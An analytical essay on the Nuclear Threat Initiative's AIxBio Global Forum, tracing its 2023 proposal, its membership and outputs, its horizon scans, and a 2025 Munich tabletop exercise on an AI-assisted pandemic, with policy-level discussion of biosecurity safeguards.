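# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposed international forum on AI and biosecurity

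## The 2023 report and its proposal for an international forum

The AIxBio Global Forum is an international group of AI developers, government officials and biosecurity experts who work to keep AI from contributing to biological accidents and attacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, convened it in April 2024. "AIxBio" is NTI's shorthand for the convergence of AI and the life sciences, and biosecurity means protection against the accidental or deliberate misuse of biology. NTI had proposed such a group in an October 2023 report. The proposal was very short and left most of the hard choices for later.

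NTI dates its founding to January 2001, when the former US senator Sam Nunn, the media owner Ted Turner and the former deputy energy secretary Charles Curtis announced an organisation to reduce the threat from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its mission has since grown to include emerging technology, which Christine Wormuth, a former US Secretary of the Army, named alongside nuclear and biological threats when NTI announced that she would become chief executive (NTI, 2025). The biosecurity programme, NTI | bio, worked on synthetic DNA before it turned to AI. Companies make DNA to order, and many of them check orders to prevent people without a legitimate use from buying the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. NTI had worked on strengthening those checks. It also had some experience of starting institutions, because in 2023 it was setting up a separate organisation for this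 work, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which launched in 2024.

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) examined what AI could do for people who engineer living systems, what that meant for biosecurity, and how to govern it without hindering useful science. Sarah Carter is a science policy consultant and Nicole Wheeler ran a research group at the University of Birmingham. Their co-authors Sabrina Chwalek, Christopher Isaac and Jaime Yassif worked for NTI, where Yassif headed the biosecurity programme. They released the report in London, alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit. NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies* notes that the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI the same day. The speakers listed in NTI's *Report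 Launch* were Wheeler, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Antonia Paterson of Google DeepMind. Diggans and Paterson had both taken part in the project, so none of the speakers was independent of it.

Most of the report records expert opinion. The team held structured interviews with more than 30 experts and then, in August 2023, a virtual workshop on the preliminary findings. They did not seek a consensus, so the findings often refer to "some experts" or "a few experts", and readers cannot tell who held a view or exactly how many shared it. The five authors developed the recommendations alone and warn that the experts may not agree with them. An appendix names 27 participants, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the White House science office. All 27 worked at institutions in the United States or Europe, which is a narrow base for a proposal about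 global norms.

### Three kinds of AI tool and the risk from each

Carter and colleagues sort the AI tools relevant to biology into three kinds. One is large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They were not designed for biology, but they can summarise published science, explain laboratory methods or help plan experiments, and people with little training can use them. In 2023 they also produced convincing false statements that a novice would struggle to notice.

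Biological design tools, which the report calls "biodesign tools", are AI models that learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and help specialists design molecules or systems. For example, a scientist might specify the molecule that a new protein should bind to. The tool then proposes sequences, and the scientist makes and tests them in a laboratory to see which work. Interviewees put the success rate at 20 to 50 percent for the most successful design tasks. Protein design tools were mature in 2023, while tools for designing whole genomes were still in development. Many of these tools come from universities, where researchers usually publish them openly, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove any safeguards.

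Automated science means handing one or more steps of research to AI, from reading the literature to running experiments on laboratory robots. An early example is Adam, a robot system that worked out the functions of poorly understood yeast genes in 2009 and needed people only to restock its chemicals and remove its waste. Research on living systems has proved hard to automate, and in 2023 scientists could automate only parts of it.

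Carter and colleagues illustrated the risk with a graph adapted from Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford. One axis is the number of people able to cause harm, and the other is the amount of harm they could do. Language models increase the number of people able to cause harm by giving knowledge to those who lack it. Design tools may increase the amount of harm possible, because they could one day produce agents worse than those in nature.

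The interviewees disagreed about much of what the graph shows. Nearly all of them thought that a malicious person could use a language model to gather information about harmful agents, but they split over whether it would help much more than a search engine. Many of the laboratory scientists expected such a person to run short of money, equipment and tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. The most definite near-term worry about design tools concerned DNA orders. Screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences, but a design tool can propose a protein that performs the same function with an unfamiliar sequence, which screening might miss. The interviewees did not know whether the tools would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen, and few of them worried about automated science. They also expected benefits, and one estimated that scientists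 could soon design new antibodies within days of obtaining a pathogen's genome. These expected benefits help explain why the report looked for safeguards and did not call for a halt.

Evidence published since 2023 gives more support to the more worried interviewees. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Only 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, though the language-model users tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The gain was large on computer-based tasks, where Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without. Rodriguez,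 Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The novices' lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the trial's result than it first seemed to.

Design tools have also advanced. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a synthetic virus, unlike any in nature, that a Stanford team designed with generative AI and announced that August. None of this evidence measures the likelihood of an attack, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is largely about that gap. NTI's language has nonetheless become stronger. Its *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, written after a 2025 exercise, calls harmful exploitation of these capabilities "a plausible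 near-term risk".

### The proposal, clause by clause

Carter and colleagues wanted a layered defence: measures on the AI models, measures at the point where someone turns a digital design into physical DNA, and better public health for when both fail. (Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, made the same plea for layers after the recent work on AI-designed viruses.) They made six recommendations:

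1. an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop guardrails, meaning any measures that make an AI model harder to misuse
2. faster and more adaptable national governance, with room for experiments that fail
3. wide adoption of guardrails that already existed, such as testing before release, refusals, limits on access and ways for users to report hazards
4. research on more doubtful guardrails, such as limits on who can obtain design tools, computing power or training data
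5. stronger screening of DNA orders, and of the customers who buy other laboratory products and services
6. much more investment in pandemic preparedness, including AI for early detection

The report's first proposal was the forum, a response to a complaint raised in the interviews. Some makers of language models had begun to work with biosecurity experts on testing, but only ad hoc and with few chances to learn from each other. Developers varied widely in how well they understood the risks. A few interviewees added that very little was known about how makers of smaller models, or developers in other parts of the world, were approaching the problem.

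The first of the proposal's four bullet points gives the forum three jobs: to develop and share best practices for guardrails, to identify new biological risks as AI advances, and to build shared resources for managing those risks. Developing practices was important because there was little settled practice to share in 2023. The interviewees disagreed about how to evaluate a model and what would count as a safe one. Some obvious tests were also off limits. For example, an evaluator would break the law by checking whether a language model could really acquire a controlled chemical.

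The same bullet point includes a more ambitious goal, that the forum "should establish global norms for biosecurity best practices" among developers, governments and the biosecurity community. A norm here is a shared expectation about conduct, with no penalty unless someone else imposes one. The report does not explain how a meeting of experts would turn its advice into an expectation that a company on another continent feels bound by.

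The forum would also hold regular meetings, at which members could raise concerns, evaluate ideas and work out solutions. This implies a standing body, and it fits the interviews, in which many experts expected to revise any guardrail repeatedly as the models changed.

Carter and colleagues want the forum's members to be AI developers from industry and academia, together with biosecurity experts "within government and civil society". Academics matter because they make many of the design tools, which lacked built-in safeguards in 2023. Such safeguards are still rare. NTI reports on its *AIxBio Global Forum* page that under 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. The proposal's wording covers experts who work for governments, but it does not make states members with delegates who can commit them to anything. Carter and colleagues also want the forum to coordinate with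 other AI governance initiatives, which they do not name.

The last bullet point says only that the forum should develop a strategy for managing "potential information hazards and confidential information". An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Confidential information is a separate, largely commercial concern, because the details of a company's safeguards may also be trade secrets, and it was unclear how much developers would be willing to reveal.

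The proposal leaves nearly everything else about the forum undecided, including its legal form, funding and authority. With companies and universities as full members, the forum could not be a treaty between states like the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it could be a charity, a trade association, a government committee or an NTI project. The report names no funder, although a few interviewees saw a role for philanthropists in international work of this sort and several wanted governments to fund coordination. The report comes closest to addressing authority in its second recommendation, which suggests that governments might explicitly empower "agile, non-governmental bodies" working on guardrails, but it does not say that the forum should be one of them. As proposed, the forum could give developers only non-binding advice.

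A few interviewees had wanted a much stronger, formal international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The only reason Carter and colleagues record for this view is that AI safety needed its own formal institution. Others replied that AI changes too fast and spans too many industries, kinds of risk and existing regulators for this type of central oversight.

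The interviews favour the sceptics, at least for biology. Nuclear inspectors deal with physical material that is scarce and hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, and many interviewees doubted that controlling it would do much for biosecurity, because developers can train many design tools on modest machines. Carter and colleagues do not take a side in the dispute, but the forum they propose would develop and share practice rather than carry out inspections.

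### Who may know what

Members of such a forum could share three kinds of information. The first is good practice, such as how to test a model before release or how to check that a user is legitimate. The second is general risk assessment, which covers where the dangers lie and how they are changing. Much of the 2023 report consists of this kind of assessment. The third is threat information, which means unpublished findings about specific dangers, such as a dangerous capability in a particular model, a safeguard that has failed or an attempt at misuse.

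Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The cases occurred between December and August. Until Anthropic published them, they were threat information that another developer might have used to look for similar behaviour among its own users, which a paper on best practice would not have helped it do.

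Carter and colleagues explicitly make good practice the forum's first job, and they include general risk assessment almost as clearly in the clause on identifying emerging risks. They do not promise threat information. Members would have "opportunities to raise concerns" and could use a meeting to describe a failed safeguard, but the proposal does not require them to do so or protect a company that does. In their third recommendation, Carter and colleagues ask developers to let users report harmful biological outputs so that the developers can improve their safeguards, but they do not ask developers to pass those reports to the forum.

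The "shared resources" are harder to categorize because developers may need hazardous information to know what their models should refuse. Interviewees' examples of information hazards included a list of especially dangerous pathogens and a database of protein functions of concern. Many interviewees wanted these resources to exist despite the danger. A few were frustrated with biosecurity experts who would not describe the risks specifically, which they said had delayed safeguards and left everyone less sure how large the risks were. One possible solution was to test models on less sensitive stand-ins for the dangerous material, but some experts warned that a safeguard might work on the stand-ins and still miss the dangerous material itself.

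Interviewees differed on who should hold the hazardous material. A few wanted to keep the work inside government intelligence or security agencies. This is the most restrictive option, and it risks excluding the companies that have to build the safeguards. Some wanted governments to support the work and share it with a restricted set of trusted developers, institutions and individuals who need it. This would get the material to people who can use it, but someone would have to choose them, and a short list is likely to favour large Western companies. Other comments in the interviews supported a more open process, which would better include developers from non-Western countries and a wider set of biosecurity experts.

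One interviewee, whom Carter and colleagues describe only as knowledgeable, argued for a formal mechanism independent of governments, saying it would be best placed to balance the need to share against the need to contain. This sounds the most like the proposed forum, but Carter and colleagues do not connect the two. They also do not describe how an independent mechanism would vet people or keep secrets, which security agencies already know how to do.

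Any international arrangement also has to deal with export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how abroad. These already cover technical information that someone could use in a biological weapons programme, but it was unclear which safety resources they cover. Interviewees familiar with DNA-screening software and databases reported significant uncertainty about whether the law covered those tools, and Carter and colleagues thought this uncertainty would probably extend to future tools for reducing AI risks. The problem is greater for an international forum than for a national one, because the law may restrict sending a file to a member abroad. Several interviewees wanted clearer export laws so that people could share information responsibly, but this is not among the six recommendations.

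## How NTI built the Forum, 2024 to 2026

NTI started work on the forum within three months of proposing it. NTI (2024) reported that it brought together experts in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and international security policy on 11 January 2024 to outline the first steps. The forum's first meeting took place online on 10–11 April. NTI counted more than 25 participants, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US, and representatives of unnamed multilateral institutions. They discussed the scope, structure and first priorities of what NTI then called the International AI-Bio Forum.

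This group was already wider than the one NTI had consulted for the 2023 report, and the participants wanted it to include countries without advanced AI as well. One participant argued that these countries would have to invest to get the benefits of AI but would face the risks even if they didn't.

### How the aims changed

After the April meeting, NTI announced three aims. They differ from those in the 2023 proposal and from the version NTI had published in January.

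| | October 2023 | January 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify emerging biological risks | Contribute to a shared understanding of the risks | Convene stakeholders to develop a shared understanding of the risks |
| Guardrails | Develop and share best practices and resources | Develop and share resources, and establish best practices | Develop a research agenda that supports the development and spread of tools and practices |
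| Norms | Establish global norms | Work toward global norms | Promote the adoption of national and global governance mechanisms |

The Forum kept the same three subjects but planned to do less of the work on each itself. In 2023 it planned to develop best practices, and by April it planned instead to write a research agenda that would help people develop them. Reaching a "shared understanding" of risks is also easier than identifying new ones, since members can agree about dangers that are already well known.

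The April list replaced "norms" with promoting the adoption of governance mechanisms. This is softer in one way, because a body that promotes adoption leaves the decision to others, but it goes further in another, because governance mechanisms include laws, which can bind a company that ignores a norm. NTI reintroduced norms that summer as the Forum's long-term goal. Its current list of objectives is close to the April one but omits the research agenda, which NTI now treats as background to the work.

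### Structure and working groups

In early June 2024 NTI took a paper on the Forum's structure to a meeting in Cambridge, England, where, according to NTI, more than 25 experts discussed it. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven existing organisations and recommends that the Forum operate for now like the World Economic Forum and IBBIS, two independent bodies that bring companies and governments together. It lists a drawback for each, and both are serious for a body that hopes to shape global norms: the World Economic Forum does not set standards or develop tools, and IBBIS may have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations.

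NTI considered more authoritative models for the long term. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes technical standards for 193 countries, but each standard takes about two years, which NTI thought too slow for AI. It also thought governments were unlikely to agree on a new UN body. The Forum could instead join an existing group such as the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, or stay independent and work with a "coalition of the willing" among states.

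The Forum was meant to become an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years, between mid-2026 and mid-2027. As of September 2026, NTI was still running it. Jake Jordan, who leads NTI's biosecurity programme, wrote that month that NTI was bringing people together through the Forum's working groups, and did not mention a separation.

These working groups do the technical work and pass the results to the full membership for discussion. NTI meant them to be temporary and to include people who could contribute to a solution. It has said little about what happens after the discussion, such as whether members vote or whether a single member can block a text. Some of the resulting papers also list NTI as the publisher, which makes it hard to tell what the Forum as a body has endorsed.

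The first two groups met online in autumn 2024. Nikki Teran's account for NTI puts the combined attendance at more than 50 experts, from major AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. The group on guardrails for biological design tools met on 25 September and discussed two main ideas:

- **Metadata.** A design tool could attach a record of how it was used to each design. A company that receives an order for unfamiliar DNA could then consult the record when judging what the customer intends. A project to standardise these records was already under way.
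- **Screening inside the tool.** Developers could check what users put into a design tool and what comes out. Comparison with known dangerous sequences would not be enough, so the group wanted research on judging harm from a protein's structure or predicted function.

The second group, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, met on 17 October and reached more general conclusions. Members wanted a reliable way to spot technical advances that change the risk, standardised evaluations of AI models with a role for third parties, and a high-level account of the dangers that they could communicate to others. One participant valued the presence of people from neighbouring fields such as DNA screening and laboratory automation, because advances there could greatly increase the risks from AI.

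The design-tool group's ideas have led to the more concrete products. Jordan describes a prototype, built with the software company Lattice Automation, that records how someone generated or modified a sequence and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so that later recipients can see where the design came from. NTI has also developed a method for screening the inputs to protein design tools. In 2026 NTI published a framework for managed access, under which developers would let only validated users work with the biological AI models that contribute to biosecurity risks. The framework drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. A third working group, on evaluation practice, followed in summer 2026. NTI announced it with its partner Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

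Teran wrote that the full Forum would meet in December 2024, but NTI's list of the Forum's activities has no entry for that meeting. The list also leaves out the Cambridge meeting and both working-group sessions, so the December meeting may still have taken place.

### Who belongs

NTI says the Forum has more than 25 members. It names the 19 "who wished to highlight their participation," so at least seven chose not to be named.

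The named members are far more international than the 2023 interviewees. About half work in Asia, the Middle East, Africa or Latin America, including Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI from China, two members from Indian institutions, and others from Singapore, Jordan and Nigeria. The list is narrower by profession, as most of those named work for universities, think tanks or nonprofits, such as RAND and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. One member works for Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, and another for the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience.

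Google DeepMind, represented by Conor Griffin, is the only frontier AI developer on the list. Anthropic came to the first meeting but is not named as a member, and neither are OpenAI, Meta or any of the Chinese companies that build leading models. The list also includes few developers of biological design tools. Google DeepMind makes some of the best-known tools, but nobody on the list comes from the Arc Institute or the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which both make prominent ones. The 2023 proposal had included academic developers among the planned members.

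The public member list includes almost no serving government officials, and nobody on it could commit a government to anything. The closest to a serving official is Nicole Wheeler, a co-author of the 2023 report, who is now listed under the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research and has no power to regulate AI. Ravi Panwar is a retired Indian general listed under a military think tank. NTI says the members include policymakers, and some of the unnamed members may well be officials who cannot make their participation public. Only one person on the public list is from a company that would have to apply the guardrails to a frontier model.

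### The 2025 statement

In July 2025 the AIxBio Global Forum issued its first public statement, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). NTI announced more than 35 signatories. The original version lists 40, and the version on NTI's website now lists 43. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. All signed as individuals.

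The signatories warn that AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology, increase the harm they can do, and weaken defences such as DNA screening and disease surveillance. They single out AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, because these are beginning to connect with laboratory equipment. They think someone could misuse AI to design a pathogen worse than those in nature "within the next few years" if guardrails do not improve, though they call the timeline uncertain.

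What they ask for is much less specific. One sentence calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms, technical guardrails and "other approaches." It contains no deadline and does not give any of these groups a task of its own. The detailed requests are in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the accompanying announcement, and they are NTI's recommendations, which the signatories did not sign:

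- Governments and private funders should pay for the development of guardrails, guided by a research agenda.
- Life science funders should consider biosafety and biosecurity when they award money, and should work with the Bio Funders Compact, an NTI initiative that helps funders spot proposals in need of extra review.
- Governments should promote best practices, as these emerge, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

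None of the three is addressed to AI companies, which appear only in the general call to industry.

The signatories also differ from the Forum's members. Of the 19 named members, 13 signed. Griffin is one of the six who did not, so the only frontier developer on the membership list has no signatory. Some of the six may have joined the Forum later. The one signatory from a frontier developer is Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, and NTI notes that affiliations do not imply an institution's endorsement. The statement is good evidence that prominent scientists in several countries, including China, share a view of the danger, but it does not commit any company to anything.

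NTI then took the statement to a 2025 meeting in Geneva, where a working group of Biological Weapons Convention members was discussing how to strengthen the treaty. According to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025), its event there was a 90-minute lunchtime panel at the Palais des Nations with three signatories: Teran, Tse and Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium. Such events give organisations access to diplomats but are not part of the negotiations, and the treaty's members did not have to respond.

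### The horizon scans

The Forum's most substantial publications are its two horizon scans, which describe current capabilities and forecast those of the next few years. Teran, who runs the consultancy Emerging Technology Solutions, wrote both. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, each scan draws on published research and on input from roughly 10 to 20 experts, and the Forum's horizon-scanning group reviews the draft.

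Teran (2026) consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published in March. She found that language models outscored human virologists on a test of expert questions in the virologists' own specialities. Design tools had moved from single proteins toward whole genomes. One team used a model called Evo to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 were viable. Advances also spread quickly. An open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, with comparable abilities, appeared within six months and needed a quarter of the computing power to train. The main constraint was biological data, much of which is too sparse or inconsistent to train better models.

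Teran forecast closer links between AI agents and biological tools over the next 6 to 18 months, along with "closed-loop" systems that design, test and refine molecules with little human involvement. Such automation would remove the trained scientist who notices that an experiment looks dangerous, which few people think of as a safeguard. She expected language models to run biological workflows at least as well as human specialists within two to five years. The experts disagreed about whether genome models like Evo were revolutionary or underwhelming, and about whether AI companies would keep up their voluntary safeguards, which followed no common standard.

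The spring scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026*, reports steady progress and few surprises in the tools. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had shown GPT-5 designing and running 36,000 experiments in a closed loop, which largely meets the winter forecast. Automated laboratories still could not switch between tasks as a human researcher does. More of the best training data was becoming private, which may keep some capabilities from malicious users but also makes those capabilities harder for outsiders to see. Two U.S. senators had introduced a bill to make DNA screening mandatory, but analysts doubted that its method, matching known sequences, would catch AI-generated designs.

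The scan's most useful criticism came from several experts who told Teran that the field had produced many tests of AI models without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, so nobody could say how a company or government should respond to a given score.

Both scans are readable and well informed, but their forecasts are hard to check because Teran mostly calls developments "likely" or "expected" without giving probabilities. The scans also date quickly, and the newest models in the spring one are from April 2026. Teran wrote that new scans would follow every six months, but in August NTI's collection had only these two, with the next due around the end of the year.

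### Outputs and adoption

NTI can therefore point to several meetings, a statement, two scans, an access framework and a working prototype, but none of its accounts identifies a developer or government that changed its practice because of the Forum. Jordan's September 2026 article celebrates NTI's record over 25 years. He cites examples of adoption from its older biosecurity work, such as a DNA-screening tool that IBBIS now distributes and commitments by scientific publishers to screen risky findings, but for the Forum he cites only proposals, methods and the prototype.

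Jordan reports one measured improvement in safeguards. After researchers showed that AI could disguise harmful proteins from DNA-screening software, what he calls a "cross-sector patching effort" raised detection to 72 percent on average, and to 97 percent for the variants most likely to work. He does not attribute this improvement to the Forum. The leading AI companies have also added biological safeguards since 2023, but Teran describes these as voluntary measures by the companies. She says the Senate bill builds on years of advocacy by NTI and its partners, but NTI took up that cause well before the Forum existed.

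Influence of this kind can be hard to see from outside. A developer might change a test after a working group conversation and never mention it, and members who keep their names off a public list are unlikely to announce what they learned. But NTI's 2024 paper said the Forum could justify remaining independent only if it showed that it could develop effective ways to reduce risk and "that key stakeholders are adopting these solutions." The Forum has begun to show that it can develop solutions, but it has not yet published evidence that stakeholders are adopting them.

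## The Munich Security Conference events, 2024 to 2026

NTI also took its concerns about AI and biology to the Munich Security Conference, which brings together political leaders, officials and security experts each February. Much of the conference happens outside the main programme, at official side events hosted by other organisations. According to the conference's *Side Events at the MSC 2026*, think tanks, government agencies, charities and companies apply to host these events, and the organisers choose mainly on the quality of the application and then on its fit with the agenda. The conference's *Side Events at the MSC 2023* reports more than 150 side events that year. Hosting one gives an organisation access to senior people, but does not mean that the conference or any government endorses its conclusions.

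NTI knew the setting well, having run four exercises on biological catastrophes with the conference between 2019 and 2022, as NTI (2022) recounts.

### The 2024 roundtable

On 16 February 2024 NTI hosted a 90-minute roundtable with the same title as its 2023 report. NTI (2024) announced that it would cover the state of AI in biology, the implications for international security, and options for governance. Three of the four speakers, Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and James Diggans, had been involved in the report. The fourth was Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security policy. He put a frontier AI developer in front of a security audience two months before the Forum first met. (NTI had launched IBBIS in the same building the day before.)

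### The 2025 exercise

On 13 February 2025 NTI ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds in stages. Ernest Moniz, then NTI's chief executive, chaired it with Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador who leads the council of the conference's foundation. The 14 participants included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Roman Woelfel, a colonel who directs the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Hayley Severance, Kevin O'Prey, Nikki Teran and Yassif wrote the account that NTI published in December 2025.

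The scenario begins in July 2026 in Ankovia, a fictional country, where doctors find an unusual disease in several cities at once. By then it has reached 13 countries, with almost 55,000 cases and 821 deaths, and scientists see signs of genetic engineering. In the second stage, four weeks later, there are more than 360,000 cases and the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators trace the outbreak to KILL-9, an extremist group with apocalyptic aims whose members include trained scientists. The group had used biological design tools and posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy what it needed.

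The third stage was set a year later, as countries began to distribute a vaccine. Participants acted as members of an international commission of inquiry and had to recommend ways to prevent the misuse of design tools. NTI describes no point at which the participants' decisions could have changed the course of the outbreak.

NTI reports a final toll of 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. These figures come from a model that Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of the consultancy Deloitte built for the exercise. The model assumes that each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. After 30 days, distancing and masks cut that by 40 percent to about 1.4, so the outbreak slows but keeps growing. Nobody has any immunity, and no vaccine arrives until day 400. One infection in ten leads to respiratory failure, which kills everyone who does not get a ventilator, and the model includes only about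 658,000 ventilators worldwide.

The 60 million deaths are part of the story, not a forecast. The designers based the rate of spread and the effect of distancing on studies of real outbreaks, but chose the one-in-ten rate of severe illness and the date of the vaccine themselves. If one infection in a hundred had led to respiratory failure, the same number of infections could have killed at most about 8.6 million people.

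Participants found the story plausible, and none of them favoured waiting to see how the risk developed. They compared KILL-9 with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al Qaeda, which both tried to develop biological weapons. They thought such groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or the authorities caught them first, and that AI could supply some of the expertise.

But KILL-9 did not have that problem, because it already had microbiologists and virologists. Participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated people could currently do what the group did, though they thought this might soon change. Some added, as many of the 2023 interviewees had, that an attacker would still need equipment and hands-on skill. The scenario is therefore a better guide to the danger from skilled groups than from novices. One participant thought AI would help terrorists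 more with attack and states more with defence, because a state that wanted biological weapons would probably already have the expertise.

### How participants rated the options

NTI gave participants six ways to prevent the misuse of design tools. For each, they considered how well it would work, how feasible it was and how much useful science it might obstruct, then recommended adopting, rejecting or further exploring it.

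| Option | Participants' judgement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access to design tools | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science | Researchers in every region need fair access |
| Incentives, such as making biosecurity a condition of research grants | Supported | Governments have most leverage within their own borders |
| Screening built into design tools | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility | The technology is immature |
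| Codes of conduct and other voluntary norms | Easy to introduce | They may not deter a determined attacker |
| Punishment, such as prosecution or sanctions | Sharply divided | Countries may never agree on enforcement |
| Controls on training data | The least support, with low feasibility | Much of the data is already public |

NTI does not give the number of participants behind each judgement, so the order is more informative than the distance between the options.

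Participants viewed managed access favorably, partly because it offered a compromise with academic culture. Researchers publish their tools openly so that others can use, check and maintain them, and participants thought a well-run access system could preserve many of these benefits. However, managed access does not limit the use of models that people have already downloaded.

The low rating for data controls is less convincing, because participants mostly rejected a broader proposal than the one NTI gave them. They objected that the data needed to train biological models is already in countless public databases. But NTI's option covered only data that was not yet public or that scientists had yet to produce, and participants hardly discussed either. The omission matters more now that, as Teran found, more of the best training data is becoming private.

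Several participants warned that codes of conduct can become "security theater", meaning visible measures that reassure people without reducing the danger. This warning is awkward for NTI, whose long-term goal for the Forum is to develop norms. It also seems to conflict with another finding from the exercise, that developers of biological AI models should take the lead in setting their own norms.

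The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider whom a norm is meant to influence. A terrorist will ignore a code of conduct, but a company might follow one and refuse the terrorist's order. Participants cited DNA manufacturers, which set voluntary screening standards through an industry consortium. They noted that these companies also acted out of self-interest, since a firm whose product ended up in a weapon could face lawsuits and heavy regulation. A university group that gives away a design tool has less to lose, so the example may not apply to many developers of these tools.

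### The finding on an international forum

The exercise's fifth finding is that the world needs "an official forum at the international level" to assess and address the risks. Participants thought the existing arrangements, the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, could not keep up with AI. Resolution 1540 requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

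They suggested that the forum could analyse specific threats, forecast the most worrying scenarios and help countries reach a shared understanding of a danger before it arrived. It could also host discussions of risk thresholds and "red lines", levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. For example, members might agree that a developer should withhold any model that passes a certain test. The experts whom Teran consulted for the spring 2026 scan complained that the field had still not made such decisions.

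However, participants did not want to create a new formal regime or give more work to existing bodies that lacked the expertise. They preferred to improve what already existed or to borrow from faster-moving fields such as banking and cybersecurity. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because a red line is useful only if someone acts when a model crosses it, and the forum would have no power to act. The idea works if the forum is responsible only for the discussion and national governments enforce the result, but NTI does not report that participants agreed to this.

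NTI also does not explain who would make the forum "official". Its own Forum has almost no serving officials among its public members, so it does not obviously qualify.

Severance and her co-authors mention NTI's AIxBio Global Forum only in their recommendations, which they say do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. They recommend that countries and other partners work through "a global platform" to develop and spread best practices, with national AI safety institutes taking part. They give the Forum as an example and suggest that more international support for it would help. The findings do not show that the participants endorsed it by name.

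The recommendation is also narrower than the finding. It calls for the platform to host a dialogue on risks and promote safeguards, but not to analyse specific threats or discuss red lines. Those last two tasks are harder and would require members to share the most sensitive information.

NTI held this view before the exercise, having called for a forum in 2023. Two days after the exercise, Yassif told another Munich audience that biosecurity needed global platforms for sharing best practice, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The exercise gave NTI an occasion to repeat its recommendation, and some prominent people there agreed with the general idea.

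### How much the exercise can support

Sixteen people, including the chairs, took part by invitation, and several had ties to NTI. Moniz ran NTI, and Joan Rohlfing, another participant, was its president at the time. Diggans and Brian Tse of Concordia AI are on the Forum's public membership list, as is Ritterson, who helped build the epidemic model. Diggans's chief executive at Twist Bioscience, Emily LeProust, also took part. NTI's *Safeguarding AIxBio Capabilities to Prevent Global Catastrophe* listed three participants as speakers at NTI's launch of the findings: Diggans, Tse and Elizabeth Cameron of Brown University. All three had signed the Forum's statement that July, along with three of the four people who wrote up the exercise.

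Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know both AI and biosecurity well, and those who do tend to join the same groups. But their agreement that the world needs an international forum is not independent support for NTI's proposal.

No frontier AI developer is on the participant list, although Anthropic had sent a speaker to Munich the year before. Participants concluded that developers should lead on safeguards, but they had not heard from the companies that build the most capable general models. Those companies could have told them which red lines they would accept, or what they would be willing to reveal to a forum.

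NTI also wrote the scenario, which began with a pandemic that AI had helped cause and ended with a commission to prevent the misuse of design tools. A participant who thought the money would be better spent on ordinary public health would have had to argue against the scenario's premise.

Goldblum and Reddie point out in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023) that a game played once describes one possible future, which may not be the most likely one. They write about military games, but the same logic applies here. To learn whether a technology makes a difference, researchers need to run the game repeatedly with and without it and compare the results. NTI did not run a version in which KILL-9 had no AI, so the exercise cannot show how much AI added to the danger. Goldblum and Reddie also warn that the people running a game can steer it towards a result that suits the sponsor.

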